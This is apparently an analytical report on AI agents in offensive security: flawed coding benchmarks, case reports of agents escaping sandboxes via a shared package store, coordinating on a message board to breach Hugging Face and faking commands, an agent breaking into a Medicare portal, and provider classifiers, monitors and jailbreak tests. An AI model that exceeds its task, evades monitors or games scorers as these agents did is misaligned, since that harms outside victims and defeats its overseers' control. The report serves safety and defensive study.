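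In 36% of the failed runs in the penetration-testing audit, the system tried an approach that had already failed in another run at the same target. Yu and colleagues attribute this to weak memory and recommend that systems carry lessons from one run to the next. However, the runs were independent, so the system had no access to what had happened in the others. The repeated mistakes look more like the correlated failures that make a second copy of a model less useful than the simple formula predicts.

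It isn't clear how much keeping a memory between attempts would help. Wei and colleagues' agent wrote itself notes after each failure, but this worked barely better than plain retries. Co-RedTeam did benefit from its memory, but that memory also held lessons from other tasks.

### Passing tests and acceptable software

Software agents can usually check their work against existing tests, which are more reliable than the agent's own opinion. But the tests can also be wrong, and may accept incorrect code or reject correct code.

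OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. The most common fault was a test that required a detail missing from the description, such as a particular function name, so a correct fix that used a different name would fail.

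OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce official fixes or exact details of some tasks from memory. Knowing the official fix helps most on the faulty tasks, since it supplies the missing detail.

At that point OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but it withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes this audit, which led the company to estimate that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken. Many of the faults were again hidden requirements. For 9.4% of the benchmark, though, the reviewers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether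 by memory, a lucky guess or an incomplete fix.

These faults affect some of the repair experiments. On Pro, Tao and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 gained far more from the benchmark's scoring tests than from tests it wrote itself. Part of that gap probably comes from requirements that appeared only in the scoring tests, which no self-written test could have uncovered. If so, the gain from a better verifier is smaller than it looked.

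Even a sound set of tests covers only part of what makes software acceptable. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by METR in which models with high benchmark scores often wrote changes that a project's maintainers would have rejected. For their own benchmark, Lu and colleagues, who work at Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, had maintainers of 36 open-source projects write down what they would require before accepting a change. A solution that fails any essential requirement scores zero, and one that meets them all earns a score that also reflects its quality. Among other checks, the grader runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, because tests that pass there don't detect the fault.

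Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks and 43% more essential requirements. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
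| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

An acceptable solution can still lose points for style, so the share of acceptable solutions is at least as high as the score and probably higher. The scores therefore don't mean that maintainers would reject more than half of Opus 5.5's work.

The scores also understate how capable the models are for misuse. In one task from the first version, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote code that printed exactly the right warnings, but the code failed an essential requirement because a later change to the project could have broken it. That weakness doesn't matter to someone who wants a harmful program to work once. A missed second copy of a bug would still be a problem for them, because the program would malfunction and testing only the reported case wouldn't reveal why.

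### What would fix each failure

A better verifier addresses false success and premature completion. If a check had shown GPT-4o-mini and Qwen that a service remained, each could have continued in the runs where it stopped too soon. That would have raised both to at most 77 successes out of 100, though some of those runs would still have failed. The check can be simple. Yu and colleagues recommend a separate program that looks for the required evidence in the raw output and uses a language model only when the evidence is ambiguous.

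The same fix would have helped less in their own study. They identified the main obstacle in each of the 291 failed runs, and it was the final check in only 11. In 74%, the agent either had not found the part of the target where the flaw could be reached or had not managed to trigger the flaw. Rejecting a false claim in those runs only gives the agent another try at a step it has not worked out. If each of the 63 runs with false claims had had one more try, at the average success rate of 19%, confirmed successes would have risen from 69 to about 81. The gain would probably have been smaller, since these were likely to be the harder targets.

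A stronger model helps more with building the attack. GPT-5.1 roughly tripled PentestAgent's successes, from 6 to 19. Yu and colleagues emphasise that faulty attacks still appeared in about 90% of PentestAgent's failures, but because there were fewer failures, the number of runs with a faulty attack fell from 48 to 38. Stronger models also seem better at meeting unstated requirements. With the move to FrontierCode 2.0, Opus 5.5's score fell by about 9 points and Kimi K3's by more than 26. More recent models may now avoid many of the hacking failures, given GPT-6.2 Astra's results on the much harder Zero Energy range.

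Lin and colleagues found that, in commercial coding agents, a stronger model can leave a larger share of its remaining errors undetected. EnIGMA's results barely changed with GPT-5.1, so a better model doesn't necessarily make up for a scaffold that suits it badly.

More turns could have let some of the 23 GPT-4o-mini runs that hit the turn limit succeed, and fresh attempts helped in the penetration-testing audit. PentestAgent with GPT-5.1 succeeded in 32% of single runs and on 50% of targets within three runs. However, the researchers had to read the records to know which runs had worked. If a user instead accepted the first claim of success, allowing three tries rather than one would raise the chance of a real success from 19% to 39% and the chance of a false one from 18% to 36%, assuming independent tries at the audit's average rates.

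More retries do the most damage when the agent repeats a failed action on a system that can't be reset, where each failure can lock an account or alert the defenders again.

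## Case reports of agents acting on live systems

A case report can show that an agent broke into a live system, but not how often agents do so. People publish reports only on some of the intrusions they notice, and nobody counts the attempts that failed unnoticed. Most authors also have a stake in the story, either as the company whose model did the damage or as the one it damaged.

Some cases are misuse, in which a person uses an agent to attack someone. In others, the agent takes an action nobody requested while working on a legitimate task. Cases of the second kind show what agents can do on real systems, but they don't show that a criminal could get a model to do the same with its safeguards on.

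### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on the ExploitGym benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent was assigned to exploit one piece of software inside the test, and nobody told the agents to attack an outside company. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's customers can use, played a smaller part. Both models ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking.

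The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access. They could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted and all the sandboxes shared. Artifactory could reach the internet, and the agents used it both to get online and to communicate.

This began two months earlier, during training. On 12 May, an agent that was missing a file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through Artifactory, and an internal team saw some of this. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A security alert the next day led staff to that run, but the on-call responders advised that the run didn't need to stop. The agents then used Artifactory so heavily that it crashed on 4 July.

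OpenAI's responders only then found that agents had taken control of Artifactory. The responders took it offline, blocked the route they knew about and rebuilt it, which also wiped the agents' messages. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt Artifactory had returned errors, but on 8 July agents got through by another route and set up a new message board.

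METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, counts roughly 1,200 agents on that board. The agents sent over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

#### Why the agents attacked

Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to find the board.

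Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret flags without exploiting anything. They had also read that ExploitGym checks whether the solver used the assigned flaw, and they assumed that OpenAI's scorer did the same. Most of what they did next was an attempt to get around that check. OpenAI's scorer did not include it, so the flags they already had would have passed, and the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

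The published accounts differ on why the agents broke in. OpenAI (2026) first said they were after test solutions, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The agents already had the flags, which fits METR's explanation better, but they also copied private benchmark files, so some may have been looking for answers.

Some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that they were outside their task. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and then went back to looking for a solution. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a third posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline.

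#### From one server to several clusters

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. The next day, another agent extracted internal secrets from one of Hugging Face's production servers. Other agents reproduced the technique, and later that day one of them ran its own commands on a server. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one place to having administrative control across several clusters (groups of connected machines).

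By 13 July they had run code on 41 production server processes, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for services including the company's messaging platform. They also altered a private code repository and proposed the change for inclusion, but it never reached Hugging Face's live software. They used four accounts on other services and took over a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal.

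The agents ran an execution feedback loop throughout. They set up a channel to send commands to the captured servers and return the results. According to OpenAI's timeline, on 12 July they patched their own scripts and reran them on Hugging Face's infrastructure. This is the clearest published example of agents repairing their own attack code on a live system whose owner had not agreed to a test.

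The message board made the loop much more effective. Copies of a model often fail on the same tasks, but the board made one agent's rare success available to all the others. The group could also continue after a mistake that would have ended a single agent's attempt. METR found that some agents took part in experiments that risked failing their own task to gain information for the group. Agents that believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway had little reason to avoid that risk.

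GPT-5.6 Sol's contribution was narrower. One Sol agent reproduced an existing exploit and ran code on a different production server, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to get broader access. Other Sol agents copied small amounts of private data with credentials that the group had already obtained. The incident is therefore good evidence that a released model without its safeguards could reuse a working attack, but much weaker evidence that Sol could have carried out the whole intrusion.

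#### How the two companies found it

Hugging Face was the first to discover the intrusion, through a combination of security signals that it sorts with language models. Its timeline, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), records about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Much of the damage happened over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests the weekend slowed its response.

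Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an autonomous attacker running on an unknown model. The company reported the attack to the police. It could not tell that nobody had ordered the attack, because the evidence was in OpenAI's records. A victim's report alone may not show whether someone misused an agent or the agent acted without being asked.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI's staff to the ExploitGym agents, which by then had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Staff began shutting the test down. On 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it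 had already replaced two of them. OpenAI announced its involvement the following day.

#### How far the evidence goes

Unusually, we know roughly how many agents were run in this case. METR writes that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so the 1,200 on the board were at most about 6% of them. But that percentage is a poor guide to the chance that a single agent would attack an outside company, because most of the agents joined something that others had started. The actions of the 700 attackers are therefore closer to one event than to 700 separate decisions.

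METR's account is independent but limited. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, focused on the period from 7 to 13 July, and delegated much of the analysis of some 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove confidential information, but METR states that the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions.

The two investigations also give different accounts of the agents' attempts to hide their work. METR found that agents successfully faked commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that no such attempt it observed changed the final logs its graders and monitors see. Both accounts could be true if the agents altered one record of a run and OpenAI's graders read another. The difference matters because later investigators depend on these records.

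The habit seems to have grown during training. OpenAI reviewed one of the internal model's training runs and found that agents searched their environment for forbidden workarounds more often as the run went on. In one training task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent gained full control of its computer, changed the time and received a reward.

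### The follow-up test

OpenAI later tested whether its models would do something similar. It took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed off-limits targets nearby, so that a model could try to compromise the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Both models tested ran without safeguards that could have stopped them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the off-limits targets in 56% of tests. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did, and still solved some of the tasks legitimately (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*).

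Sol's 56% is far higher than the share of agents that found the message board in July. The test used only very hard tasks and put the forbidden targets within reach, whereas the agents in July first had to find a way out. Neither figure can be used to predict what Sol would do for an ordinary customer with safeguards on.

Astra's result of zero is harder to interpret without the number of tests. If OpenAI ran 100, a true rate of about 3% would still be plausible. OpenAI also designed the test after the incident and used the same incident to strengthen Astra's training, so Astra may have learned to avoid this particular situation. The test does show that a model can be better at hacking than Sol and much less likely to attack the wrong target. But OpenAI's description of the test doesn't mention a shared message board, and in July messages from other agents had drawn hundreds of agents into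 the attack.

### The Medicare portal breach

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been told to hack something, but a month earlier another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website while researching medical spending. AFP's account in Gulf News, *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026), says the breach happened during training exercises for rating models' performance. The internal agent lacked the usual public safeguards and could reach the open internet.

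Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run its own commands on the server without an account or password.

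The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. Reading that file back gave it a simple but reliable check, which confirmed that its instructions had worked. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or passwords, deleted anything or kept a way back in.

When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, he said the agent had written files to an internal server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) noted that OpenAI's public account did not confirm this. OpenAI's email to the government did confirm it, at least for the one test file. The article also points out that the website exists to give statistics to the public, so some of what the agent retrieved was open to anyone. It was still a break-in, because the agent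 ran instructions on the server and read non-public files.

No person intervened during the breach, and the website's operators did not notice it. OpenAI found it only by reviewing what it describes as billions of past training and evaluation runs, and had documented it internally by 12 August. On 10 September, its security team emailed the agency responsible at an address for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff first saw the message about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

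A single agent did this on an ordinary research task, with no message board and no instruction to hack. In that respect, the case is more worrying than the Hugging Face incident, although the damage was far smaller. When its attempt on the first target failed, the agent moved to another. The persistence that makes an agent useful for debugging can also cause harm if the agent treats a refusal as another error to work around.

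It is unclear how rare such cases are. One serious case among billions of runs would be a very low rate, but most of those runs probably never involved an outside system, and a search can find only what its designers thought to look for.

### An espionage campaign run largely by an agent

The best-known case of deliberate misuse is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and described that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

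The attackers chose the targets and built a scaffold that gave the agent standard security tools. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work, from exploring networks and testing weaknesses to sorting stolen data. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack to decide whether to move from exploration to active exploitation, whether to use stolen credentials to move deeper into the network, and what data to take.

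Mistakes in those decisions had the most serious consequences, and the agent was often wrong. Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The penetration-testing audit later found the same weakness under controlled conditions.

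A person who checks results at a few points can make up for a poor verifier with a modest amount of work. The attackers could also tolerate many failures because they had about 30 targets.

Anthropic had a good view of the agent's actions through its logs, but its report contained no technical indicators that outside researchers could use to check the account. The 80% to 90% figure is also an estimate of the agent's share of the work, and the small remaining share can require most of the skill. A person who knows which credentials are worth using may contribute more than an agent does in hours of scanning.

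In February 2026, the security firm Gambit Security disclosed a later campaign against the Mexican government after recovering the attacker's own materials. According to *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, one operator used two AI platforms against nine government targets over about seven weeks. The firm judged that the operation would previously have needed a team. Because a person directed the work throughout, the case is better evidence that AI saves labour than that an agent can finish an attack alone.

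Both campaigns were working operations against real victims, but neither shows that a novice could have done the same. The first group was a state-sponsored team that could build its own scaffold, and the Mexican operator's skill is hard to judge from the result.

### Malware that calls a language model

In all of these cases, the agent ran on computers that its operator controlled and sent commands to the target from there. Malware that has reached a victim's machine can also contact a language model and have it write code or commands. In principle, such malware could read its own errors and repair itself without an operator.

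Google's threat intelligence group described several examples in its November 2025 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used one of them, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. The program prompted an open-weight model for commands to gather documents and information about the computer, ran the commands without checking them, and sent the output to the attackers. It had no step for fixing commands that failed.

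Another program, PROMPTFLUX, was built to ask Google's Gemini to rewrite its code so that it could avoid detection by antivirus software. In the version that Google analysed, the developer had disabled the function that would have applied the changes, and Google judged that the program could not yet compromise a victim's network. Even a finished PROMPTFLUX might not have been able to repair itself, because code can be rewritten to avoid detection without correcting its faults.

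PromptLock came closest to a full loop, but it was a research prototype. The security company ESET found it in August 2025 and announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware. Researchers at New York University then identified it as their own work. They had designed it to run an attack from start to finish without human involvement, with a language model writing the code for each stage, and had tested it only in controlled conditions.

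| Program | Status in 2025 | Role of the language model | Self-repair in a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Used against Ukraine | Wrote commands to collect information | None; commands ran unchecked |
| PROMPTFLUX | In development | Meant to rewrite the program to avoid detection | None; rewriting was disabled |
| PromptLock | University prototype | Wrote code for each stage of an attack | None; never used in one |

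Newer malware may give the model a larger role. Talos, Cisco's security research group, reported a program that iTnews described in a September 2026 headline as letting commercial AI models "call the shots". The headline suggests that the models choose the program's next step, but not that they can fix a step that fails.

The lack of a confirmed case of self-repairing malware is weak evidence about what attackers can do. Such malware has to contact its model from the victim's machine, and each failed command may alert the defenders. An agent on the attacker's own computer can repair its code where defenders can't see it and send the victim only the working version. The espionage group worked this way in 2025, so it had little need for malware that could debug itself.

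## Safeguards that AI providers place in the loop

An attacker who repairs code on their own computer can hide the work from the victim. But if the agent uses a hosted model such as Claude or GPT-6, every turn passes through the provider's servers, including the failed program, the error message and the request for a fix. The provider can see this work and stop the job at any turn.

### Where a provider can intervene

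The first safeguard applies when the model receives a request. Developers train models to refuse certain tasks, and OpenAI now also trains its models in simulated agent environments to avoid harmful actions as well as harmful answers.

A misuse classifier, a separate AI system that monitors the model's inputs, outputs or internal activity, can stop a turn that the model would otherwise have completed. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI runs a fast classifier on every conversation to find messages about hacking or biological and chemical risks. A slower model then reasons about the flagged content and blocks high-risk responses. For higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors Astra's internal activity as it writes. If that activity suggests a harmful answer is coming, the system withholds the text until a second check finishes.

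A provider that hosts the agent's tools can also cut them off from the internet. The agent can then write and debug a program but can't deploy it on someone else's system. This restriction is only as reliable as the software that enforces it. In the Hugging Face incident, agents got out through a shared package store. In a later test, OpenAI gave its models 22 challenges based on the kinds of software it uses to run and isolate agents. Astra broke 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. OpenAI surrounds such software with further layers of isolation, so one break would not free an agent. When the tools run on a customer's own machine, the customer controls the network instead.

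OpenAI's misalignment monitor reads Astra's reasoning and actions when Astra uses tools, and can pause or end the conversation partway through a long task. It looks for an agent that goes beyond its user's instructions, for example by deleting files without being asked. An agent that faithfully follows a criminal's instructions is not misaligned in this sense, so stopping it is mainly a job for the misuse classifiers. Because the monitor runs alongside the agent, a harmful action can finish before the monitor intervenes. On some customer connections, the monitor can raise an alert but can't pause the task.

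Blocking an action does little good if the agent treats the block as another error to work around. OpenAI tested for this with auto-review, an automatic check that can deny an agent's proposed action. After a denial, Astra never tried to get around the check, but GPT-5.6 Sol did in 7.3% of runs, mostly by retrying nearly the same command.

Providers can also act against an account. OpenAI reviews accounts that cross its risk thresholds, for instance by repeatedly trying to chain exploits. It may then watch the account more closely, apply stricter refusals, restrict what the account can do, or close it.

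### Stopping a late repair

A block can matter even after many permitted turns, because a program that almost works may be useless. The user keeps the code written so far but has to find the last fault alone. An expert might manage that, but a novice who depended on the agent for debugging probably could not. OpenAI reasons similarly about biological and chemical weapons. It worries less about one harmful answer slipping through because an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting to succeed.

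Long jobs also give a classifier many chances to catch harmful activity. GPT-5.5's successful runs on ExploitGym averaged 257 calls. If a classifier caught only 1% of harmful calls, each independently of the others, it would flag 92% of runs of that length. False alarms add up in the same way. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless calls, it would interrupt 23% of harmless jobs of that length. OpenAI warns customers that its checks may sometimes stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks.

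The 92% is too high if the classifier's mistakes have a common cause. A jailbreak that gets one harmful call past the classifier may work on every later call too, in which case the extra calls add little chance of detection. The user may also be able to reword a blocked request and carry on.

Closing an account can end the effort, whereas blocking a request only adds a failed try if the user can retry. Suppose each try at a step has a 10% chance of success and a 5% chance of getting the account closed, with no other limit on tries. The agent would then finish a ten-step job only 1.7% of the time. If the chance of success were 70% instead, it would finish 50% of the time. Closing accounts is therefore most effective against weak models that need many retries. It is less effective against an attacker who can open a new account and continue from saved work.

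### Which debugging Fable 5 allows

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. They are the same model, but Fable has classifiers that make it safer for general release, while Mythos is available only to approved users and has some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories. A task is "dual use" if both attackers and defenders have reasons to do it.

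| Category | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Ordinary debugging, fixing known flaws, taking malware apart to study it | Allowed, apart from false alarms |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Many requests allowed, but a large fraction blocked |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, penetration testing, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Blocked for general users |
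| Prohibited | Writing, improving or debugging malware | Blocked |

Debugging can fall into the first, third or fourth category, depending on what the program is for. A program that encrypts files but fails on long file names needs the same repair whether it is a backup tool or ransomware. The error message alone doesn't show the program's purpose, so the classifier has to rely on the rest of the code and the conversation. There is usually more of both late in a job, which is another reason a late repair may be easier to judge than an early request.

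In uncertain cases, Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and it is larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

An agent's loop can continue after a request is blocked. At launch, Anthropic set Fable 5 to pass blocked requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and tell the user. Opus 4.8 is still good at hacking, and succeeded in about three-quarters of its attempts at Cybench puzzles in tests by Kassianik and colleagues. The arrangement therefore mainly withholds the extra ability that Fable 5 has over a model the public could already use.

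The rules have changed little since. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation.

### Tests of Fable 5's classifiers

In Anthropic's own tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive tasks. The tests were set up to block responses outright instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, and did not include attempts to evade the safeguards. An outside partner sent single harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and avoiding detection. Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

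Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful tasks. They found none in over 1,000 hours, but outside testers have found partial weaknesses in the safeguards.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a stricter classifier that the company trained in response to one such report. The classifier blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

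Another internal test more closely simulates a persistent attacker. An automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a short offensive task, and could restart or go back a few steps whenever the classifiers blocked it. This gave the attacker its own feedback loop for getting past the safeguards. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more realistic ones.

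Anthropic has drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks of cyber safeguards, from informational to critical. The rating depends on how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to use in an attack, and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak that takes skilled prompting and many retries scores low on ease of use. That score makes sense for a person typing requests, but may understate the danger if an attacker can automate the retries.

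### Astra's refusals and monitoring

OpenAI put more of its effort for Astra into the model's own refusals. In its tests with jailbreak prompts, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Given the number of prompts, OpenAI estimates plausible ranges of 88% to 94% for Astra and 54% to 64% for Sol, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Part of the gap arises because OpenAI used attacker models to write test prompts that could defeat earlier GPT models, which puts Sol at a disadvantage. To check that Astra had not simply learned to resist familiar attackers, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker not used in Astra's training.

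A refusal rate for single requests is also a poor guide to how a model handles a user who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, at least one of eight attempts would succeed 51% of the time. For Sol, the figure would be over 98%. Real attempts are not independent, and the calculation leaves out the classifiers, so neither figure is the chance of defeating the whole system. OpenAI also ran a stricter test in which the attacker adapts over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attacks. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

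OpenAI then tested the model and its classifiers together. Previously reported jailbreaks produced no qualifying exploits on ExploitBench. A search for new jailbreaks found some that got the model to help with exploit development, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

For accounts that seem risky, OpenAI can switch Astra to a stricter setting that refuses most dual-use requests. OpenAI has also expanded the context its monitoring covers for those users.

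Monitoring may become harder as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information there. In passages of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. Astra also sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when told to. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules in ordinary alignment tests, so these results are more a warning about what monitors could miss than evidence that Astra is hiding anything.

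### Refusals on hacking puzzles

Kassianik and colleagues' comparison of attack and defence provides outside evidence of how often these safeguards stop an agent. Each model made 117 attempts at Cybench puzzles. Terra and Luna are smaller versions of GPT-5.6.

| Model | Attempts refused, of 117 | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 65.8% |
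| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 79.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash (open-weight) | 0 | 86.4% |

The low scores at the top of the table are due to safeguards rather than a lack of skill. Sol solved all 11 puzzle attempts that it did not refuse, and Terra solved 77 of 78. Fable 5 refused every time before taking any action, so the safeguards stopped the loop at the start.

The test ended each attempt at the first refusal, so it doesn't show how the models would have responded to someone who kept rephrasing. An attacker could also get a lot of help from an older model, GPT-5.5, which refused only 7 attempts and solved all the others.

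The same models rarely refused to help with defence. When they searched security logs for evidence of an attack, Fable 5 refused in 5 of 93 runs and the GPT-5.6 models in none. Refusals may be more common in the many defensive tasks that look more like hacking than searching logs does.

Kassianik and colleagues reran the GPT-5.6 models after OpenAI had verified their account. Sol's success rate on the puzzles rose from 9.4% to 87.2%. Because refusals had caused all of Sol's earlier failures, looser safeguards are the most likely explanation for the rise. But something else probably changed between the runs, since Sol's score on the defensive questions fell from 91.4% to 78.8%. The researchers do not attribute the changes to verification alone.

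### Blocked defenders and verified access

Security professionals object that the safeguards get in their way. Valentina Palmiotti, IBM's head of offensive security research, wrote that Fable 5 rejected "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post", according to SC Media. Determined attackers may be harder to stop, and the same article quotes a description of the safeguards as "speed bumps rather than barricades".

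Anthropic's figures look milder, with fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions triggering the switch to Opus 4.8 at launch. The Hacker News points out that this includes correct blocks, so false alarms affected even fewer sessions. But the average covers all Fable users, most of whom never ask about security, so a penetration tester would run into blocks much more often.

False alarms seem to be decreasing. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests in early testing than Fable 5.1, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards just as strong. If that is right, and the requests were similar, most of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

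Providers' main approach is verified access, which loosens safeguards for users who prove who they are and what they do. OpenAI's version for Astra is called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits (small programs that show a flaw is real) with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks that an organisation runs on itself, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced cyber tasks, many of which presumably fall outside the programme's defensive purpose.

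Anthropic's Project Glasswing began with about 50 participants, who could use Mythos to look for flaws in important software, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). In October, Anthropic opened a wider program with three levels of access, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Applicants need a paid plan or a business account, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

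Requiring approval for access gives AI companies a say in which defenders get the best tools, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out. A small security firm that waits for approval could lose business to one that already has it. Attackers also have reason to steal verified accounts. OpenAI includes this among the threats it plans for, and requires individual members to turn on extra account security before using Daybreak Blue.

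Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a partial safeguard. Customers can have Mythos scan their code, but they can't give it instructions directly. The provider runs the loop behind a fixed interface, and the customer receives only a list of flaws and suggested fixes. Someone who wants to misuse the model therefore can't ask it for an exploit or steer the next repair. This works for a company that wants to fix its own software, but not for a penetration tester whose job is to write exploits. Anthropic also still chooses which products can use the model.

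### Harmless parts of a harmful job

A harmful program may consist of parts that look harmless on their own. OpenAI's list of threats includes users who combine permitted steps from different conversations, accounts and products. A classifier that checks only one part may lack the information to justify blocking it.

AI providers look for misuse across conversations. OpenAI does this for accounts it considers high-risk, so the review starts only after a user does something that looks risky. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Neither company can see the parts of an attack that a user builds with another company's model, and keeping records longer raises privacy concerns for businesses with sensitive data.

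Splitting the job also takes away much of the loop's benefit. The user has to know which parts are needed, divide the job into them and put them back together. Each part may pass its own tests while the whole program fails, and an agent that sees only one part can't debug how the parts connect. If the user shows the agent the whole program, the classifier gets the context it was missing. Splitting is therefore a more serious problem with expert attackers than with novices, who gain the most from an agent that finishes the job.

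### Models outside a provider's control

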